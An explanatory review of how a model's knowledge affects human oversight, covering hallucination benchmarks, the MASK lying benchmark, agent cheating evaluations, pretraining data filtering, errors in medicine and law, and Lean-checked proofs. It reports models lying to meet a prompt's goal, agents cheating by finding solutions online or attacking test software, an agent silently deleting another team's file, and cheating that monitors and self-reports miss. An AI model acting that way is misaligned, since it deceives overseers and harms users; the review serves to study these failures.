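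Larger models got more questions right but did not get fewer wrong, because they also attempted questions that smaller models had avoided. Training on instructions and human feedback also made models avoid far fewer questions, almost none in GPT-4, but they largely gave wrong answers instead. A reader can easily see that a rambling reply has not answered the question, but may accept a wrong answer in the expected form.

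Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to mark the models' responses. The participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could tell were hard. They marked reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. It is easy to check that "quoting" uses all the letters of "ngiotuq", but finding the largest city within 27 km of Toronto takes a map and population figures. These results compare easy questions with hard ones, so they don't show whether a larger model's wrong answers were more convincing than a smaller model's.

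### Knowledge and willingness to guess

More recent tests separate what a model knows from how readily it guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an AI agent to write 6,000 short factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. The questions were meant to be ones only an expert could answer. Models could not look anything up and were told that declining to answer was better than answering wrongly.

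The researchers, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measured how often each model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

They also gave each model an overall score, which is the percentage it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. These published figures are enough to work out the rest of the table below. The first row comes from the September 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, where Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The other rows are from 2025.

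| Model | Right, out of 100 | Wrong, out of 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | about 24 | about 73% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | about 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | about 39 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | about 31 | about 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | about 22 | 26% | 58% |

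Claude 4.5 Haiku knew the least and was the most likely to decline to answer. It still gave more wrong answers than right ones, and an overseer who accepted everything it said would have been wrong more often than with any other model in the table. Claude Fable 5.1 usually guessed when it didn't know, but it knew so much more that only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. More knowledge can therefore help an overseer with honest errors, even if the model often guesses when it doesn't know.

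A model can also know a lot and rarely guess. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this Google model's 4.2% rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate has the same definition as before, Gemini 4 Carbon gave at most two or three wrong answers per 100 questions. The 4.2% figure comes from a later version of the test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the table. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributes part of another recent Google model's improvement to fewer hallucinations.

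Reasoning ability did not reliably predict how much a model knew or whether it declined to answer when it didn't know. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general tests of ability but had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that did worse on general tasks, was among the more reliable on facts. To help separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning, researchers could match models like these on reasoning but not on knowledge, show their wrong answers to the same people, and compare how many went unnoticed. AA-Omniscience counted the models' errors but did not involve human overseers, so it did not measure how easy the errors were to spot.

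A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact, either. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that leading models have stored nearly all the tested facts but often fail to recall them. A test based on a model's answers can therefore underestimate what the model has learned.

### Lies about facts the model knows

Researchers need to know what a model believes to distinguish its lies from its errors. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this distinction with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a verifiable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

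The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. In separate prompts, they ask about the same fact three times neutrally, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another AI model reads all the replies and records the claim in each. The model has lied if its reply to the first prompt contradicts its belief.

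For example, a prompt might cast the model as a press officer whose employer wants to say that the poverty rate was below 5%. The model has lied if it writes that the rate was 4% but answers 11.4% when asked neutrally, whereas it is honest but wrong if it says 4% both times.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. For 27 models, the researchers also compared accuracy and honesty with the computing power used in training, a rough measure of scale. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from +100% if the order is identical to −100% if it is reversed. Larger models tended to know more, with a correlation of +87.3% between computing power and accuracy, but they also tended to lie more, with a correlation of −59.9% between computing power and honesty.

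MASK's definition of a lie may explain some of this. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief of the model's, so a model can't lie about a fact on which it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and a large one about 90, and each lies in half of the cases where it has a belief. The small model tells 25 lies and the large one 45, even though their tendency to lie is the same. Ren and colleagues did find that larger models' beliefs were more consistent.

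A model can also become more honest without learning new facts. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of one small Llama model by 12.2%, and adjusting the internal activity of a slightly larger one raised its score by 13.1%. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty mainly to how developers design and fine-tune their models.

MASK counts only false statements, so it leaves out selective disclosure, where broad knowledge should be more useful. Ren and colleagues also did not ask people to spot the lies, so the correlation with honesty shows how often models lied, not how well.

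### Differences in how often models cheat

Tests of cheating by AI agents cover newer models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cheating on security tasks in which a model has to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the task. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked the software that ran the test.

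All five models cheated at times, but AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to do it more or less. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, the newer GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training have a large effect.

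Rates differ much more in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from both sources.

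| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

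The differences in cheating rates are also hard to explain by knowledge. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, yet it is less capable than Google's newer models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 12 points higher than Flash on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Faisal reports that the Gemini 4 models cheated in only 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. If broad knowledge strongly encouraged cheating, the newer models should have cheated more often.

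A model that rarely cheats can still be hard to catch when it does. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in ordinary use, someone who rechecked 50 randomly chosen runs would find no cheating about two-thirds of the time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same person would almost certainly find some.

AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, though it did not measure this. It used an automated monitor to detect cheating, and it treats the measured rates as minimums because the monitor could have missed some cases. If more capable models hide their cheating better, the monitor would miss more of it, and they would look more honest than they are. Asking the models was not a reliable check either, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often did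 not mention the cheating.

### Removing a subject from what a model learns

Researchers can better isolate the effect of knowledge by training two models from scratch in the same way, except that one never sees text about a certain subject.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered training data at Anthropic to make models less useful to someone trying to build weapons of mass destruction. A small language model scored every document for harmful content, and the researchers removed those above a chosen score. They replaced these with other documents, so that the models trained with and without filtering had the same number.

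The filter lowered the model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its results on general exam questions, computer code and ordinary prose did not fall significantly. Stricter filtering lowered its results most in harmless chemistry and biology.

Even the unfiltered model knew little about the dangerous subjects, so there wasn't much to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues also tried adding a second filter, based on a larger model. It had been the best at recognizing harmful documents in a preliminary test, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the documents in that test, which AI models had written, were too different from real training text.

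They left open how much of the lost knowledge people could restore. Separate experiments partly answer this, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained without text about biological threats. These models resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, and their unrelated abilities showed no decline. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results, so anyone who can add text to a conversation can supply what filtering removed.

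Unlearning is an alternative in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One method trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, and another finds and alters the parts of the model that seem to store the knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues point out that people can often still draw out the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and that the process can damage useful abilities. Incomplete removal could be worse for an overseer than doing nothing, because people might relax their checks on a model that fails every test on a subject but still has the knowledge.

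Both filtering projects were about misuse, and neither tested whether people found the filtered models easier to oversee. Researchers could test this with a similar design. They could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with material on the law of evidence removed, then have both argue for the same false claims about hearsay to people with no legal training. If the two models were otherwise equally good at writing and reasoning, a lower false positive rate for the filtered model would be good evidence that knowledge makes lies harder to detect.

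Such a result would not necessarily favor filtering, because a model that knows less also makes more honest errors. If filtering raised the number of wrong answers from 10 to 40 and lowered the false positive rate from 80% to 40%, 16 errors would go undetected instead of 8. Filtering would help against a model that told 10 lies with or without it, since the number of undetected lies would fall from 8 to 4.

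### The case for narrower models

A developer could extend filtering from dangerous subjects to everything a model doesn't need for its job. A coding assistant, for instance, has little use for surgery or the law of evidence. Without that knowledge, it would have less to draw on if it tried to mislead people about those subjects. If the model covers only one field, an employer could also more easily find overseers who know as much as it does. Chen, Tucker and colleagues similarly suggest leaving out some writing about how AI models might misbehave and avoid oversight.

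The main weakness of this argument is that narrowing a model doesn't remove its knowledge of the subject people consult it about. A legal assistant has to know law, and a client who doesn't will still be unable to check its answers. Narrowing the model protects that client only against deception that draws on other subjects, such as the psychology of persuasion.

A capable model may also reconstruct knowledge that the developer filtered out of its training data. Even if a filter removed every textbook on evidence law, a model could infer much of the hearsay rule from court decisions that apply it. Removing those decisions would also remove much of what the model learns about contracts and criminal law. Chen, Tucker and colleagues face the same problem in science, where general knowledge can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. They leave open how precisely a filter can separate the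 two.

Much of these models' usefulness also comes from their broad knowledge. A programmer building software for hospital billing may need help with medicine, insurance law and code in the same conversation. A search tool can supply some missing facts, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge to search well. A model that doesn't recognize an acronym, for example, may search for the wrong thing.

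Search could still make narrower models easier to oversee. If a model has to look up a legal rule, the overseer can see which page it used and check it, as the judges in the hidden-text debates could rely on verified quotations. A model that answers from memory leaves no such record. Filtered models can use information from a prompt, which is a weakness when the aim is to prevent misuse but could help oversight if the overseer can see what the model read. A model could still choose its pages selectively, and many people would not open them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but are more willing to decline to answer, may suit this kind of work because they can recognize when to look something up.

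## Evidence from medicine, law, science and mathematics

Showing people a model's sources helps only if someone reads them. Court records contain more than two thousand cases in which material invented by an AI model entered a legal dispute. Records like these come from real work with real consequences, which most experiments lack. But they include only the errors that somebody found, and calculating an error rate also requires a count of all the uses.

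According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each of them asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be more than 23,000 dangerous answers a week. A journalist could easily find a dozen people who had been harmed, but those cases wouldn't show whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in 100.

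Records also overrepresent errors that are easy to catch. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite an invented case and 1,000 that misread a real one. If courts notice 90% of the invented cases and 10% of the misreadings, the record will contain 900 invented cases and 100 misreadings. Someone who studied only the record would think that lawyers invented cases nine times as often as they misread them.

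Tests in which experts mark every answer avoid both problems, but they measure how often the model is wrong rather than how often its users would fail to notice.

### Health advice and clinical notes

In a study for the journal *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that half of the answers could plausibly have led a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The researchers rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

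The chatbots' references were 40% complete on average, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list, partly because some cited sources did not exist. The chatbots still sounded confident throughout and declined to answer only two of the 250 questions.

These figures probably make today's chatbots look worse than they are. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models toward misinformation and ran the test in February 2025. According to PsyPost, the versions they used included ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer chatbots on a wrist injury, and 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and none of the 44 met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

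Invented references have been slower to disappear. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, with a similar range for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves fewer false references to catch but also gives readers fewer sources to check its answers against.

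In Tiller and colleagues' test, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where research is extensive and well organized. Even there, about a quarter of the answers were problematic, according to beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). The chatbots did much worse on nutrition and athletic performance, where good evidence is scarcer and online advice often conflicts. This fits the idea that better knowledge reduces honest errors. The test doesn't show whether the remaining errors were harder to spot, because no patients judged the answers.

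Knowing medical facts is also different from combining them into a safe treatment. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* compared chatbots' intravenous feeding plans for critically ill patients with plans based on pharmacists' work. Every chatbot plan had at least one significant safety problem, and nearly a quarter had a critical one. The chatbots were better at choosing amounts of energy and protein than of electrolytes and micronutrients. A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose by recalculating it, but a patient's relative who reads the plan would be unlikely to notice the error.

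When an AI model drafts clinical notes, the most important knowledge is about the patient, and the overseer can have more of it than the model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a 2026 study at Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their own notes with the help of AI-generated drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students' revised notes generally kept their quality.

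First-year students don't know much medicine, so expertise is unlikely to explain this. They probably avoided the omissions because they already had their own notes. A doctor who takes over the case and sees only the AI draft has nothing to compare it with, and may not realise that the duration is missing or that it would have changed the diagnosis. The draft would mislead that doctor in the same way as selective disclosure, without any intent to deceive.

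Two-thirds of the students called the AI notes helpful as a first draft, while 21% thought the tool might make them worse at learning to write a good note. If the 21% are right, relying on drafts could eventually make the overseers less skilled as well.

### Invented and misread court cases

The best-known record of AI errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically citations of nonexistent cases. The company Vaquill reports that the database contained 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Less than ten months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported a total of 712, about 90% of them decided in 2025.

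The total therefore tripled while models were becoming more accurate. More people may have been using AI to write legal documents, and courts may have started checking citations more carefully. The database can't separate these causes, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Charlotin also points out that the database covers only fake citations that a court has dealt with.

In one of these cases, the US government had denied a claim for Social Security benefits, and the claimant's lawyer appealed to the federal court in Arizona with a brief that cited 19 cases. Three of them, *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, did not exist, although each citation had a case number and the initials of a judge who really worked at that court (Cronkite News, 2025). On August 14, 2025, Judge Alison Bachus ruled that 12 of the 19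 citations were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" and sanctioned the lawyer.

Broad knowledge can supply convincing details like these initials, but anyone who searched for *Brown v. Colvin* under that case number would have found that the name and number did not match, even without understanding Social Security law.

The lawyer had the training and an obvious reason to check the brief, so a knowledge gap doesn't explain why the invented cases reached the court. The lawyer may have trusted the text without checking it, as many participants did in experiments on AI advice.

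Other professions have had similar failures with claims that are easy to check. Axios reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is changing people's sense of reality. A reporter who covered AI lost their job after publishing quotations that a model had made up. In both cases, asking the people quoted could have revealed the problem.

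Misreadings of real cases take more work to find. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that Charlotin's database also covers false quotations, misrepresented cases and decisions that later courts overturned. In one entry from October 2025, a Washington State court warned a self-represented litigant who had misrepresented one real case. To find such an error, a reader has to open the decision, work out what the court decided, and compare the facts with those of the new dispute. A non-lawyer who only confirms that the case exists may become more confident in a false claim, as in the hypothetical excited utterance example.

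Giving models access to a legal library probably makes a larger share of their errors harder to detect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with such access still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A tool that retrieves real decisions is less likely to invent one, but it can still claim that a decision supports an argument when it doesn't.

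Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake when answering everyday questions about public rules. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, British fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked a selection of the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But several models described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, and some presented outdated rules as current. A person in Scotland who looks up such a rule may find it on an official website and not realise that it applies only in England.

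### Experts and AI models as error-finders in science

Even if misreadings are harder to catch than other errors, a document's author should be among the people best able to catch them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues tested this at NASA and the University of Minnesota. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scientists asked an AI system questions about their own papers, then assessed its answers. The researchers identified 20 types of error in seven categories from 68 questions and answers. These included invented citations, made-up technical terms and failures to combine information from several papers.

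One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer described a real test but left out the main one, from which the engineers learned most of what they needed to improve the array. A model developer who read the answer noticed that it lacked detail, but only the scientist noticed that it also misrepresented the order of the tests.

Ten more scientists assessed answers about their own papers. They readily noticed wrong and incomplete statements but overlooked some subtle fabrications and citation errors, which the list of error types then appeared to help them find. The study had no comparison group, so a second look without the list might have helped as much. Still, it suggests that the invented 27% improvement in memory, which the paper's author spotted at once, was an easy error to catch.

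Models can also look for errors. Slava Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, describes a study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California in which 15 models reviewed clinical research reports containing methodological errors. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most. Human reviewers had found about 27%.

The human figure comes from an earlier study in which 607 people reviewed the first of the two sets of papers. Those papers had been public for years, so a model could have learned about their errors during training. To reduce this risk, the researchers added a second set, made up of randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them. The fixed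 key makes it harder for AI judges to favor models like themselves, though it may not remove that bias entirely.

A model's broad knowledge can help its overseer when an error takes much less knowledge to confirm than to find. For example, if a model points out that researchers did not assign patients to treatments at random, a journal editor who knows little about statistics can check the methods section.

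This is less useful if the model raises many false alarms, and Gomenyuk doesn't report how many there were. Suppose 10 of 100 papers have a serious error, and a model finds 9 of them but also raises a serious objection to 60 of the 90 sound papers. The editor then has 69 warnings, and only 9 (13%) are correct. An editor with little expertise would struggle to tell which 9, and might start ignoring all the warnings.

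Hamroun (2026) suggests in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* that this danger is real. Four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, had published that year. Three-quarters of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for every article, so its recommendation gave an editor no information. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

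Some of the harsh reviews may have been correct, because published articles often have real problems that their reviewers missed. The detection rates are harder to reconcile with those in Rust's study. The flaws Hamroun wrote were specific to each article's field and may have been subtler than the 14 standard types. Two of the four models were also open models, which tend to be less capable. Improvements between model versions could also explain some of the gap. As recently as November 2025, He and Bian concluded in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* that models could not reliably detect methodological flaws in reports of trials.

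Researchers can also compare reviews by asking people how good they are. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews written by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews AI had written, and they preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

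Editors may have rated some reviews highly only because they looked thorough. Planted errors are a better test of whether a reviewer catches mistakes, because a fluent review that misses the error gets no credit.

### Proofs checked by a computer

Mathematicians can go further and have a computer check whether an argument is valid. Many now use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works correctly. They write definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean, which checks that every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. As with the interactive proofs discussed earlier, the person relying on the result doesn't have to trust whoever produced it.

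In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that any program solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about the result the same week in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He had not checked the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". There was a Lean proof, Anthropic had published a paper, and two other researchers had already posted simpler versions of the argument. An expert could therefore accept a model's surprising result, which people had missed for decades, without first following the model's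 reasoning.

Lean proves only the formal statement, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. For 3-SAT, the Lean version gives a slightly weaker limit on the algorithm's running time than the paper does, but that limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates how easily a formal statement can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural attempt to write it in Lean would be:

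For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, both sides equal zero. Lean would still accept the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass.

An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote the condition as "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would meet it, so the theorem would hold trivially and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The proof would be valid, but a person who saw only that Lean had accepted a theorem called "Fermat's Last Theorem" would be misled about what had been proved.

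Xena found a simpler mismatch in a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. This wasn't deception, because OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever code was included would be wrong about one time in eight.

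A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original quickly, but some statements rest on many definitions. The formal version of a theorem classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

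When OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, the main task became checking whether the statement it had proved matched what was meant. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the work. In the second statement of *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

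According to Douglas and colleagues' statement of November 25, the first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Lean could not have revealed the weakness, because the first theorem was true and its proof was valid. Finding the weakness took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory.

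The committee accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean doesn't check credit either. To see whose ideas a proof uses, a reader has to know the earlier literature and understand how the argument works, not just confirm each step. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

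Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller concern. Xena mentions a past bug of the kind that can let Lean accept an invalid proof. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader had gathered from better-informed people that such bugs seem to appear only in examples designed to trigger them. Another replied that a group of unsupervised AI agents might find a way to construct such examples. Training that rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts would reward it for exploiting these bugs, much as it would for weakening the theorem.

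### What it costs to check a claim

In each field, a non-expert can check some claims quickly and others hardly at all.

| Field | What a non-expert can check cheaply | What still takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether Lean accepts the proof | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Science | Whether a paper contains a quotation or figure | Whether the method justifies the conclusion |
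| Medicine | Whether a cited study exists | Whether the advice suits this patient and what it leaves out |

Checking is easiest in mathematics because a program can determine whether a whole argument is valid, however much more the model knows than its reader. The work falls mostly on the author, who has to write the proof in a language the program can check, such as Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that an earlier write-up of the same proof had not mentioned it, yet it was very complicated to express in Lean. For some results in computational complexity, formal proofs are about 1,000 times as long as the human version. AI models now write most of this code, which makes the method practical. The reader may also need a powerful computer. Xena describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last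 Theorem that ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

In legal work, a search can expose an invented case in minutes, and courts could run one automatically on every brief they receive. No similar search can confirm that a real case supports an argument, but an opposing lawyer has the training and incentive to check. No one is appointed to challenge scientific claims, and a reader who doubts a result may have to repeat the experiment. An AI reviewer can do part of the challenger's job by pointing to specific passages for the reader to examine.

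Health advice is the hardest of the four to check. Whether it is correct depends on facts about the patient that the model may never have asked for, and the outcome often doesn't show whether the advice was right. Most headaches go away whatever the patient does, so someone who followed bad advice may recover and trust the chatbot more next time. A patient who gets worse may blame the illness. Patients also usually ask alone, so nobody reviews the answer as an opposing lawyer would review a legal filing or a journal editor would review a paper.

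Even easy checks help only when someone does them. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not verify AI-generated text, mainly because nobody around them was paying attention to the errors.
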